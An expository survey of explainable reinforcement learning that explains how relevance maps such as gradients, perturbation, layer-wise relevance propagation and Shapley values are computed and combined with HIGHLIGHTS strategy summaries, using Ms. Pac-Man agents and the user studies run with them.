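# Combining local relevance maps with global explanations for reinforcement learning agents

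## Agents, local explanations and global explanations

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Many recent agents choose their actions with a neural network, and a person can't tell from the network's weights why it chose an action. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to explain these choices. Local explanations cover a single decision. For instance, a relevance map (also called a saliency, attribution or attention map) scores each pixel or other input feature by how much it influenced one choice of action. Global explanations describe how the agent behaves across many situations, for instance with a short video of selected moments. A joint explanation combines the two, so that a person can see both what the agent tends to do and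 which inputs its choices depend on.

### An agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, trained agents to play the Atari 2600 game Ms. Pac-Man, a set-up that contains the basic concepts of the field. The player steers Pac-Man through a maze full of pills while ghosts chase him. An ordinary pill earns 10 points. A power pill earns 50 and briefly turns the ghosts blue, which lets Pac-Man eat them. The first ghost eaten earns 200 points, the second 400, the third 800 and the fourth 1,600. Cherries move through the maze at random intervals and earn 100 points. The player starts with three lives and loses one whenever Pac-Man touches a ghost that is not blue. A new maze appears once Pac-Man has eaten every ordinary pill.

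At each step the agent receives a state, which here comes from the screen alone. *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2024) describes how the software prepares this state. It merges each frame it uses with the one just before, because the old console did not draw every object in every frame. It then converts the result to greyscale, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels, and stacks four such frames into one state of 28,224 numbers. Stacking matters because a single image does not show which way a ghost is moving. The agent has nine actions, eight for the joystick directions, including diagonals, and one for doing nothing. It picks an action every fourth frame and repeats it in between.

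The reward is normally the rise in the game's score over those four frames. Huber and colleagues varied it to produce three agents that behave differently, without giving any of them instructions on how to play. The regular agent received the ordinary score. The power pill agent received a reward only for eating power pills. In practice, the software gave this reward whenever the score rose by between 50 and 99 points, because Pac-Man cannot reach a power pill without eating an ordinary pill directly before it. The fear-ghosts agent received the ordinary score and an extra penalty of 100 whenever a ghost ate it.

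The rule by which an agent chooses an action in each state is its policy. Training aims at a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the return if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Pac-Man is at a junction. If he turns left, he will eat a blue ghost three steps later for 200 points, which are discounted to 200 × 0.9³, or about 146. If he turns right, he immediately earns 10 points for a pill, but the ghost escapes. If the rewards are otherwise the same, an agent with accurate Q-values goes left.

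The agent has to learn these estimates from experience. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard rule, known as Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

After each step, the algorithm compares the old estimate with the reward received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state s′. It then moves the old estimate part of the way towards this new figure, and the learning rate α sets how far. A table could hold all the estimates for a very small maze, but Ms. Pac-Man has too many possible screens, so a neural network is used instead. The deep Q-network, or DQN, which Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2015, passes the stacked frames through three convolutional layers, which detect patterns in small patches of the image, and then through two layers that combine those patterns. For Ms. Pac-Man it outputs nine Q-values,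 one per action, and the trained agent takes the action with the highest value. Actor-critic agents such as A3C instead use a network that outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of how good the current state is.

Huber argues that such agents are harder to explain than, for example, a program that labels photographs. An action may make sense only because of what comes later, as when Pac-Man crosses an empty corridor to reach a pill a dozen steps away. The reward also specifies the goal only indirectly, so a strategy can surprise people and still be the best one for that reward. For example, the power pill agent gets no reward for eating a blue ghost, which human players would see as the main purpose of a power pill.

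### What an explanation can cover

A local explanation accounts for one decision in one state, such as why Pac-Man turned left at a particular junction with a ghost behind it. A relevance map explains the decision in terms of the input, usually as a coloured layer over the screen that is brighter where pixels had more influence. One technique for computing the relevance scores is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the network's output back through its layers to the input. Local explanations can also take other forms, such as a counterfactual explanation, which is a slightly altered screen on which the agent would have acted differently.

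A global explanation describes how the agent behaves across many states. A strategy summary does this by example, with a small set of states or short clips. Alternatively, researchers can record many of the agent's decisions and fit a simpler surrogate model, such as a decision tree, to imitate them. Huber points out that in the wider literature on explainable AI, "global" tends to mean an account of a model's whole logic. A strategy summary conveys only the policy that the agent has learned and leaves the viewer to work out any logic behind it.

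The border between local and global explanations is not very sharp. Saulières, who reviews more than 250 papers, finds no agreement on how to classify them, and sorts them by whether they explain a policy, a particular sequence of interactions or a single action. Explanations of a sequence fall somewhere between local and global. A decision tree that imitates the whole policy also explains any single decision if one follows that decision's path through the tree, and Huber accordingly lists surrogate models as a global method with local uses. It seems safest to use "local" and "global" to describe how much behaviour an explanation covers, regardless of the algorithm that produced it.

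Explanations also differ in whether they are added after training or built into the agent. Researchers can compute relevance maps for a trained agent that nobody designed with explanation in mind. In reward decomposition, by contrast, the agent learns a separate Q-value for each source of reward, perhaps one for pills and one for dying, and adds them up to choose an action, so every choice comes with a breakdown. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, count this as an advantage over relevance maps, because the breakdown faithfully represents the model that makes the decision. However, someone has to build the agent that way. Agents whose entire policy is readable are more limited still, as the examples that Huber reviewed in 2024 all worked on short lists of meaningful features, and none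 on raw images like the Ms. Pac-Man screen.

Septon and colleagues' argument is about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation is true of how the agent decides. Usefulness is the degree to which an explanation helps people do a task, such as predicting the agent's next move or picking the better of two agents. The two can easily differ. A map that always highlighted Pac-Man and the nearest ghost would look sensible to most players even if the network relied on something else. A printout of all the network's weights would be perfectly faithful, but no one could use it. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by computation, for instance by altering the pixels that a map marks as relevant and measuring how much the output changes, and they test usefulness in studies with human participants. Huber argues for doing both. The computed measures only approximate faithfulness, because there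 is no independent record of what a network relied on to check a map against, and they don't show whether a person can understand the result.

### What each kind leaves out

Suppose that in a single frame Pac-Man heads for a corner and the relevance map highlights the power pill there. This frame would fit at least two of the three agents. The power pill agent is rewarded for the pill itself, while the regular agent may be heading for it because it can eat ghosts afterwards. To tell them apart, a viewer has to see what happens next and what happens on other screens, with the ghosts near or far, blue or not, and the map for this frame shows none of that. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023), which is about helping people compare agents, describes the growing interest in global methods in similar terms: local explanations can be informative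 in critical states but still fail to convey the overall strategy.

Some evidence for this comes from image classifiers, which make one-off decisions and ought to be the easier case. Huber and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw relevance maps predicted a classifier's output better than people who did not, but were still right only about 60% of the time. Alqaraawi and colleagues, who ran one of the experiments, concluded that explanations of single instances need to be accompanied by global information.

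Clips without maps have the opposite gap, because they show what the agent does but not what it responds to. Suppose that in every clip Pac-Man turns back at a certain junction as a ghost approaches. The network may be responding to the ghost, as most viewers will conclude, or only to Pac-Man's own position, having learned that this corridor tends to end badly. The clips would look the same either way, and viewers could tell the difference only if the summary included a screen where the corridor is safe. Huber regards this reliance on the viewer's interpretation as a notable limitation of strategy summaries. The summaries also require behaviour that people can watch. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes them as useful for visual tasks but unsuitable for agents such as personal assistants, whose input is of another type.

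The case for a joint explanation is that the clips cover a range of situations, while the maps show which inputs were relevant to the agent's decisions. Neither can replace the other, even when both seem to be about the same object. Huber and colleagues suspect that their agents did not draw directly on the things that earned them reward, at least not in the way a human player would. If so, someone who inferred the agent's goal from the brightest part of the map could be quite wrong.

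Huber and colleagues point out that a relevance map always belongs to a particular state, so anyone who shows a map has already chosen a state, which is a global decision. Their user study could compare summaries with and without maps, but it could not include a group that saw maps alone, because the frames for the maps still had to be chosen somehow. The closest alternative was to draw states at random from recorded play, which favours situations that come up often. Each summary contained only five states from an agent's 10,000 recorded steps, so they prepared ten different random summaries in case a single one turned out unusually good or bad by chance.

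They note that most studies of local explanations choose which states to show implicitly, and that this choice may substantially affect what participants understand. Anderson and colleagues, for example, picked meaningful states by hand for an earlier study of relevance maps. By the same reasoning, a paper that prints three striking maps in effect presents a three-frame strategy summary with no rule for selecting the frames. Strategy summaries don't depend on relevance maps in the same way, since a clip makes sense without a map on it.

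Local and global explanations each supply information the other lacks, but only experiments can show whether people do better with both. Viewers may not be able to use all the information, since maps on a moving video are a lot to take in. When Huber and colleagues added relevance maps to summaries, the benefits were mixed.

Researchers combine local and global explanations in four main ways. They can lay relevance maps over a summary of the agent's strategy. Huber and colleagues did this with a version of HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that selects states where the choice of action matters most. They can average the maps from many states into an attention profile that shows the share of relevance on each object or input channel. They can group similar maps and check whether each group corresponds to a distinct strategy. Or they can use the relevance scores when fitting a surrogate model of the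 policy. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from agents with small networks that play games or perform control tasks, and it does not support claims about other kinds of system.

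## How a relevance map is computed for one decision

A relevance map for one decision in Ms. Pac-Man scores each of the 28,224 numbers in the state, or at least each of the 7,056 pixel positions. Researchers compute these scores in four main ways. They calculate how the network's output would respond to a tiny change in each input, alter patches of the screen and run the network again, divide the output among the inputs layer by layer, or average an input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. They also have to choose which output to explain. The simplest choice is the Q-value of the action the agent took, but there are several others, and they lead to different maps.

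### Gradients

The most direct method takes the derivative of the output with respect to each input:

R(i) = |∂Q(s, a) / ∂sᵢ|

Here sᵢ is the brightness of one pixel in one frame, and R(i) is large if a slight change in that brightness would change the Q-value a lot. Simonyan and colleagues used this method for image classifiers in 2013. They used backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains the network, to compute all the derivatives in one backward pass. Huber lists two groups that applied the same idea to DQN agents in 2016.

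Later variants change where the backward pass stops or how it treats each layer. Grad-CAM takes derivatives only as far back as the last convolutional layer, so it marks broad regions of the screen. Guided backpropagation uses a modified backward pass that continues to the pixels. Multiplying the two maps gives guided Grad-CAM, which shows fine detail inside the regions Grad-CAM marks.

A derivative measures how sensitive the output is to an input, which can differ from how much that input contributed. For example, suppose a neuron has three inputs with values 3, ½ and 1 and weights 1, 2 and −1. The neuron multiplies each value by its weight, which gives 3, 1 and −1, and adds the results to get 3. The derivative for each input is its weight, so a gradient map ranks the second input first, even though the first input contributed the most to the output.

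Derivatives also describe only the effect of tiny changes. A ghost remains recognizable when its pixels are slightly darker, so the derivatives for those pixels could be close to zero even if the agent would have gone the other way without the ghost.

### Perturbation

Perturbation methods make a larger change and measure what happens. In the simplest version, which Zeiler and Fergus proposed for image classifiers, a black or grey square covers one patch of the screen at a time. The relevance of the patch is the drop in the output:

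R = Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)

where s′ is the altered state. Greydanus and colleagues designed a gentler change for game-playing agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017). They blur the patch:

s′ = s ⊙ (1 − M) + A(s) ⊙ M

A(s) is a blurred copy of the whole screen, M is a mask of numbers between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask is a bell-shaped bump with a standard deviation of five pixels. The screen is therefore most blurred at the centre of the patch, and the effect has almost vanished fifteen pixels away. Greydanus and colleagues interpret the blur as adding uncertainty about location, since the network still receives signs of an object but can't place it exactly. They then score the patch by how much the outputs change:

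R = ½ ‖π(s) − π(s′)‖²

Here π(s) is the list of the network's scores for all actions (for a DQN, its nine Q-values), and the formula takes half the sum of their squared changes. The procedure repeats this at regularly spaced points and interpolates the pixels between them.

Every action counts in this formula, including those that had no bearing on the choice. Puri and colleagues proposed a more selective score, called SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), in *Explain Your Move* (2019). Huber sets out its steps for a DQN. The first is to turn the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives action a the share exp Q(s, a) of the total over all actions. Two quantities follow:

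Δp = P(s, a) − P(s′, a)

K = 1 / (1 + KL)

Δp is the fall in the probability of the chosen action. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and here it compares the shares of the remaining actions before and after the change. K is 1 if the patch leaves those shares alone and falls towards 0 as they shift. The relevance is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low:

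R = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose an agent has three actions, with Q-values of 2 for left, 1 for right and 1 for up, and it goes left. Blurring the score display lowers all three Q-values by 1. Blurring a blue ghost on the left lowers only the Q-value for left, also by 1. The simple difference is 1 for both patches. The formula of Greydanus and colleagues gives 1.5 for the score display and 0.5 for the ghost. SARFA gives 0 for the score display, because the action probabilities do not change, and about 0.39 for the ghost, because the probability of going left drops from 0.58 to 0.33. All of these numbers are valid, since the score display affected how much reward the agent expected and the ghost affected which way it went.

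Because SARFA measures relevance to a particular action, it can also produce several maps for one state. Puri and colleagues show separate maps for the top three moves in one chess position, which a score summed over all actions could not provide. SARFA suits Ms. Pac-Man less well because, as Huber points out, left and up-left are interchangeable in many states. If SARFA is explaining left and blurring a ghost makes both actions less attractive, it treats the change to up-left as a change to an alternative and lowers the ghost's relevance, even though both are the same move in effect.

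The map also depends on the kind of alteration. Most Atari games have a dark background, so a black patch over a ghost in effect deletes it, and the map shows whether the ghost's presence mattered. A grey patch adds something new to the screen, and a blur mostly tests whether the ghost's exact position mattered. Iyer and colleagues removed whole objects instead of using patches, but they had to train the agent with information about the objects as an extra input.

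Two popular methods from image classification hide many parts of the screen at once. RISE multiplies the screen image by each of thousands of random masks and scores each pixel by the average output when that pixel was visible. LIME divides the screen into segments of similar colour, blanks out random combinations of them, and fits a simple model that predicts the output from which segments remain. The model's weights are the relevance scores.

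### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, leaves the input as it is. It starts from the output for one decision, say a Q-value of 8, and divides this amount among the neurons in the layer below. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, and so on down to the pixels. Huber and colleagues define the method by two conditions on the amount R(j←k) that neuron k passes down to neuron j:

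Rⱼ = Σₖ R(j←k)

Σⱼ R(j←k) = Rₖ

A neuron's relevance is the sum of everything it receives from the layer above, and it passes on exactly that amount to the layer below. Every layer therefore has the same total relevance (the conservation rule), and the relevance of all the pixels adds up to the Q-value.

The conditions leave open how a neuron divides its relevance, and different versions of LRP do it differently. Under the z⁺ rule, each input receives a share in proportion to its positive contribution:

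R(j←k) = z⁺ⱼₖ / (Σₙ z⁺ₙₖ) × Rₖ

The contribution zⱼₖ is the value of input j times its weight, and the plus sign means that negative contributions count as zero. The rule also leaves out the bias, a constant that the neuron adds to the sum. Suppose the neuron from before, with contributions of 3, 1 and −1, has received a relevance of 8. The positive contributions total 4, so the first input receives three quarters of the relevance, or 6. The second receives 2 and the third receives 0.

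Huber and colleagues use an argmax rule for some layers, under which the input with the largest contribution takes everything:

R(j←k) = Rₖ if j has the largest zⱼₖ, and 0 otherwise

The same neuron now passes on 8, 0 and 0. The total is still 8, so the conservation rule holds.

In a DQN, LRP-argmax applies the argmax rule only between the convolutional layers. It first uses the z⁺ rule to pass relevance from the Q-value down through the two upper layers to the last convolutional layer. It then uses the argmax rule to follow the strongest contributor at each step down to the first convolutional layer. The final step to the pixels uses the z⁺ rule again, because the argmax rule would leave only a few isolated pixels, and colouring in the whole patch behind each selected neuron would lose the differences within the patch. The method resembles guided Grad-CAM in that one step chooses the regions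 and another fills in the detail.

Huber and colleagues wanted a sparser map because they planned to overlay it on videos. The videos run at 30 frames per second and the agent makes a decision every four frames, so a new map appears about every 0.13 seconds. That is too little time to study a detailed map or weigh the evidence for and against an action. They also cite a review by Miller, who found that people usually prefer explanations that select some of the causes to those that list them all. On a Ms. Pac-Man screen, the z⁺ rule marks nearly every object, while LRP-argmax marks mainly the area around Pac-Man. In the driving game Enduro, the z⁺ rule marks the other cars and the edges of the road, and LRP-argmax marks only the cars ahead.

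One could also keep the z⁺ map and show only its highest values. Huber tried this with the top 42 values. In the shooting game Space Invaders, the result was close to the LRP-argmax map, but in Ms. Pac-Man the same cut-off removed Pac-Man's position. A threshold would need tuning for each game, and discarding values breaks the conservation rule.

The argmax rule also discards information, though this is harder to notice because the totals still add up. If two inputs contribute 3 and 2.9, the first gets all the relevance and the second gets none. An unmarked object may therefore have contributed almost as much as a marked one at every step. In Space Invaders, the player can shelter from enemy fire behind three obstacles. LRP-argmax marks only the outermost aliens, which are the ones the player can hit, and Huber concludes that the agent pays no attention to the obstacles. But the z⁺ map of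 the same screen marks all three obstacles. The LRP-argmax map seems to be good evidence of which inputs contributed most, but weak evidence that the agent ignored the others.

Conservation should also make maps comparable between states, since a state with a higher Q-value has more relevance to distribute and a brighter map. But Huber and colleagues rescaled each state's map to a maximum of 1 before adding it to their videos, so brightness in the videos shows how relevance is distributed within a state but not how large the Q-value was.

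### Shapley values

Altering one input at a time can miss relevant inputs when each is enough to produce the same decision. Suppose two ghosts block a corridor, one behind the other, and either would be enough to make Pac-Man turn round. Hiding only one doesn't change the decision because the other is still there, so a method that hides one ghost at a time gives both a relevance of zero.

Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by considering every combination of inputs. Let v(C) be the output when only the features in the set C are known. The Shapley value of feature i is:

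φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over all sets C that do not contain i, and n is the number of features. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the features in C come before i when all the features are revealed one by one in random order. The second bracket is the difference that i makes once the features in C are known. In the corridor, suppose the probability of turning round is 0.2 if neither ghost's position is known and 1 if at least one is. Revealing a ghost's position adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so each position has a Shapley value of 0.4. Shapley values always add up to the total change, here the rise from 0.2 to 1, and they are the only scores that satisfy a standard set of four fairness conditions.

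The calculation also needs a definition of what it means for an agent not to know a feature. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) uses a framework called SVERL, which averages over the states that the agent visits under its own policy. If only a ghost's position is known, v(C) is the average probability of the action over all visited states with the ghost in that position, with more weight on states the agent visits often. Perturbation, by contrast, can feed the network screens that never occur in the game.

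The framework covers three targets: behaviour, prediction and outcome. Behaviour is the probability of an action. Prediction is an estimate of the return, such as the agent's own. Outcome is the expected return itself, and a feature's effect on it is how much the expected return would change if the agent had to act without that feature in this one state and then played normally. A feature can affect one target much more than another. For example, if two corridors are equally good and the agent always takes the one further from a ghost, the ghost's position strongly affects the agent's behaviour but hardly affects the outcome.

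Exact Shapley values are hard to compute because the number of feature subsets doubles with each added feature. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, twenty have more than a million, and the 28,224 numbers in a Ms. Pac-Man state have so many that the count is about 8,500 digits long. Each v(C) is itself an average over many states. One can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of subsets, but the estimation has to start again for every new state and whenever the policy changes.

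Beechey and Şimşek's FastSVERL trains neural networks to predict the values. For explanations of behaviour, it works in two stages. The first network learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from a state in which a placeholder replaces a random selection of features. Many states look the same once these features are hidden, so the network's best prediction is the average of the action probabilities across those states, which is v(C). The second network outputs one score per feature. It learns to make the scores of the features in any set C add up to v(C) − v(∅), the change from hiding every feature to revealing those in C. A final correction divides any remaining gap equally among the features.

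Once the networks are trained, the scores for a new state take very little computation, and training can continue as the agent's policy changes. Explaining outcomes is harder, because each combination of a state and a set of features is a separate reinforcement learning problem. FastSVERL handles all of these problems with one policy and one value network that take the state and the feature set as additional inputs.

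Beechey and Şimşek prove that the predicted values are exact if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best possible solution. In practice, training rarely guarantees either condition, so a reader could mistake an error in one of these extra networks for a fact about the agent.

### What the map explains

A Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good one action is compared with the others, whereas an image classifier's score for a label concerns only that label. Huber recorded Ms. Pac-Man states with Q-values around 1 and others with Q-values around 50. Suppose that going left is worth 50 and going right is worth 49.5. A map of the Q-value for left accounts for all 50 points, most of which the agent would expect whichever way it went. To find out why it went left, it is better to explain the half-point difference. This is easy with gradients, because the derivative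 of a difference is the difference of the derivatives, so any pixel that raises both Q-values equally drops out. Another option is to subtract the average Q-value of all the actions from the chosen action's Q-value, which gives an estimate of that action's advantage.

The score display in Ms. Pac-Man reflects how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose a direction. Huber reports that none of the SARFA maps he looked at for this game marked the score, while the other perturbation methods he tested marked it frequently. Someone who took those other maps as reasons for a move would conclude that the agent uses the score to choose its direction.

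Some DQN agents separate the two parts themselves. A dueling network has one branch for the value of the state, S(s), and another for the advantage of each action, A(s, a), and combines them:

Q(s, a) = S(s) + [A(s, a) − average of A over all actions]

Huber extends LRP to these networks by dividing the Q-value between the branches in proportion to their positive contributions. If the state contributes 8 and the bracketed term contributes 2, the state branch receives 8 of the Q-value of 10 and the other branch receives 2. He colours the resulting maps red and green so that a viewer can distinguish what made the situation promising from what favoured the action. If both contributions are negative, there is no evidence in favour of the action and no relevance to pass down.

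For an ordinary DQN, LRP-argmax starts from the Q-value of the chosen action, but the resulting maps do not discriminate well between actions. Huber and colleagues ran sanity checks that replace the learned weights with random ones layer by layer. They found that the maps did not sufficiently reflect the upper layers, where the network's scores for different actions diverge. The maps are therefore better suited to showing which parts of the screen contributed to the decision than to showing why the agent went left instead of right.

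Actor-critic agents output their action probabilities and their estimate of the state's value separately, whereas a Q-value combines how good the state is with how good the action is. Greydanus and colleagues make a map for each output, showing the policy in blue and the value in red. If an agent goes left with a probability of 0.99, the evidence for going left can weaken considerably before the probability changes much. Greydanus and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the action scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities.

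A state contains four frames. Gradients and LRP assign separate scores to each frame, so one decision produces four maps. The perturbation methods that Huber describes alter the same position in all four frames and produce a single map. Covering a ghost in this way removes both its position and its movement, so the map can't show which of them the agent used. With separate maps, relevance where the ghost was in the oldest frame may be a hint that the network is using its movement, although the old position could also matter for some other reason.

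Repeated actions make it harder to match a map to a moment in the game. Between two decisions, Pac-Man is still carrying out an earlier choice while the ghosts keep moving. Huber therefore shows the map for the newest frame of each state at the moment of decision and blends each map into the next on the frames in between. This reduces flicker, but a viewer who pauses the video on one of those frames sees a mixture of two maps that doesn't explain any decision.

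### Cost, detail and access

| Method | Access needed | Work for one map | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | The network's weights | One backward pass | Single pixels, or broad regions with Grad-CAM |
| Perturbation | Inputs and outputs | Hundreds or thousands of runs of the network | Limited by the size of the patch or segment |
| LRP | Weights, the activity of every neuron, and a rule for each type of layer | One forward and one backward pass | Single pixels, in fewer regions with LRP-argmax |
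| FastSVERL | Outputs and recorded play | Very little, after training the extra networks | One score per feature |

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* classifies gradient maps as specific to a type of model and perturbation maps as independent of it. Saulières describes model-independent methods as treating the agent as a black box, but most perturbation methods still need numerical outputs. If only the agent's chosen move is available, one can see whether a patch changed the move but not how much it shifted the Q-values.

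The time perturbation takes depends mainly on patch size. For an 84 by 84 image, the method of Greydanus and colleagues needs 441 altered screens with a blur of radius 4 and 7,056 with a radius of 1. Huber timed both on the same graphics card, at about 1.5 and 23 seconds per map. That is acceptable for five selected states, but all 10,000 steps of one of his recordings would take about four hours for the coarse maps and 63 hours for the fine ones. RISE took about 5 seconds with 3,000 masks, and LIME took up to 34 seconds, depending on how it divided the screen. LRP needs much less computation because it reuses values the network already computes when choosing an action. Without a graphics card, it can be faster than gradients.

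Perturbation methods also have many settings, such as the size and colour of the patch and the number of masks. Huber tried 4,918 combinations across five methods and chose between them with an insertion test, which reveals the most relevant pixels first and measures how quickly the output recovers. He warns against the common practice of adjusting the settings by hand until the maps look reasonable, because the resulting maps can be convincing without matching how the agent decides.

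## Placing relevance maps on a summary of selected states

The most direct way to make a joint explanation is to pick a few moments from an agent's play and show them as a video, with each frame coloured by its relevance map. To choose the moments for their Ms. Pac-Man agents, Huber and colleagues adapted HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an existing algorithm that was designed for simpler agents and not for use with relevance maps.

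### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses states

Most of what an agent does is dull to watch. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give the example of a self-driving car that spends an hour stuck in traffic. A viewer may stop watching before the part worth seeing, when the car has to brake for a pedestrian. Amir and Amir therefore limit the summary to k clips, each showing l consecutive states and the actions taken in them, and look for the clips from which a viewer can learn the most about the agent. They compare the summary to the highlight videos that sports scouts use, except that it should also include failures.

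Their criterion is state importance, the amount the agent expects to lose by choosing a different action:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The score is close to zero when every action leads to about the same return, and high when one action leads to a power pill and another into a ghost. Torrey and Taylor had earlier used the same measure to decide when an agent teaching another agent should give advice, given that it could only give a limited amount.

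HIGHLIGHTS computes this score at every step while the agent plays 50 simulated games. The summary has room for five clips. Until it is full, the algorithm can add any state. After that, a new state replaces the least important one in the summary only if it is more important. Each clip covers 40 states: the selected one, the 29 before it and the 10 after it. After adding a state, the algorithm waits 50 steps before considering another, so that clips don't overlap.

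This spacing rule can make the algorithm miss important states. Suppose a state with an importance of 25 just makes it into the summary, and 20 steps later Pac-Man faces a choice with an importance of 80. The second state is too close to the first to be eligible, but it comes after the first one's clip has ended. Amir and Amir accepted selecting states as the agent plays because it saves time and memory and lets the algorithm run during training. A program that works from a finished recording can avoid the problem by selecting the most important state first.

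The most important states in a game often look alike, so the summary can end up with five versions of the same scene. To prevent this, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. Suppose the five clips have importances of 90, 85, 80, 40 and 30, and the first three all show Pac-Man slipping past a ghost. If the agent then reaches a similar escape with an importance of 70, HIGHLIGHTS would drop the clip rated 30 to make room for it. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV would compare it with one of the three escapes and reject it, which keeps the two less important but different scenes in the summary. The most similar state may still be very different, so HIGHLIGHTS-DIV can reject a new kind of situation because an unrelated clip is more important.

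### Tests with viewers

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on a simpler version of Ms. Pac-Man than the Atari game. Pac-Man has at most four moves, and the agent calculates each Q-value as a weighted sum of seven features, without a neural network. The researchers trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, watched summaries of two agents with the score hidden and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents each time they picked the better agent.

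In the first experiment, 40 people saw three kinds of summary: clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, clips drawn at random, and the first five clips of play. The odds of a correct choice with HIGHLIGHTS were about 12 times those with the first clips and 2.4 times those with random clips. But the difference from random clips was significant only for the agents with 400 and 2,000 games of training. The first clips were particularly misleading when people compared the worst agent with the best, apparently because the best agent took more risks early in play.

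The second experiment replaced the first-clips summaries with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and had 48 new participants. Compared with random clips, the odds of a correct choice were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Amir and Amir found a significant difference between the two algorithms for only one pair of agents, those trained for 200 and 400 games, where the odds were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Participants often explained that they had seen the weaker agent get caught by a ghost, which the more varied summary happened to show.

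That pair was also the hardest to compare, since the two agents' average scores differ by only 470 points, against 1,094 for the next closest pair. So diversity helped most with the hardest comparison, although this is one pair of agents in one game. Huber and colleagues' retelling is inconsistent about which pair was hardest. It is the medium and the best agent in their main text, but the two weaker agents in a caption, as in the original.

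Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, people judged the 400-game and 2,000-game agents more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary don't know what it left out, so they assume they have seen enough.

Participants also rated which summaries were more helpful, and in the first experiment they significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS only for the best agent. One explanation is that a good agent has more skills to show, such as luring ghosts towards a power pill before eating it. Another is that the weaker agents had less accurate Q-values, so the algorithm picked worse moments for them. If an agent has not learned that a corner is dangerous, its Q-values will give that corner low importance, and the summary will leave out a weakness the viewer would want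 to know about. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents to reduce this problem.

### A different measure of importance

When Huber and colleagues moved the algorithm to the Atari game, the difference between the best and worst action no longer picked out useful states. They think the larger number of actions may be the reason. Some of the Atari agent's nine actions overlap, such as left and up-left. An agent can do well without ever using some of these actions, and two of their three agents were clearly biased against certain ones. The estimate for an action the agent rarely tries can be arbitrarily low, and the old measure depends on the lowest estimate in every state. They therefore compared the two best actions instead:

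I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a)

The change can reverse the order of two states. Suppose one state has Q-values of 10, 9.8, 4 and −20, and another has 12, 6, 5 and 4. The old measure gives them scores of 30 and 8, and the new one gives 0.2 and 6. In the first state the agent has two almost equally good options, and the −20 may be an estimate that training never corrected. In the second, every alternative lowers the expected return by at least half. Amir and Amir also noticed that the worst action can be one the agent would never consider, and they mention the variance of the Q-values as a possible replacement. In this example, variance would still rank the first state higher, at about 152 against 10, because of the −20.

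But the −20 could also be accurate. If the two best actions are left and up-left, and both take Pac-Man down the same safe corridor, then turning the wrong way does lose 30 points. The new measure still gives this state 0.2, so the summary will probably leave it out. It will probably also leave out a state where Pac-Man has two equally good ways to escape a ghost. The new measure therefore selects states with a single good option, which only partly overlap with the dangerous states. Merging actions that have the same effect before computing the score would fix the first case, but not the second.

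### From recording to video

Running a deep network at every step takes longer than adding up seven features, and generating the relevance maps adds more time. Huber and colleagues therefore recorded 10,000 steps of play for each agent and built the summaries from the recordings, which also makes the results easier to reproduce. They left out the first 250 frames of the game, when the game does not respond to input. Because the game is deterministic, they also made the agent do nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30, before following its policy.

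The program sorts the recorded states by importance, according to Huber, or by Q-value, according to the 2021 article, and works down the list. It skips any state that is too similar to one already in the summary or in the clips around it, measuring similarity by the Euclidean distance between the two states' pixel values. Huber and colleagues drew 1,000 random states from the recording, measured the distance between every pair, and set the threshold at the third percentile of these distances. They chose 3% after looking at samples, because it left no obvious duplicates for any of the three agents.

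Pixel distance is a crude measure of how similar two situations are. A ghost covers little of the screen, so a state with a ghost beside Pac-Man may be close in pixels to one where the ghost is at a safe distance. Two nearly identical escapes may be further apart in pixels if Pac-Man has eaten half the pills in between. The threshold can remove repeated scenes, but it can't guarantee that the five remaining states cover different parts of the strategy.

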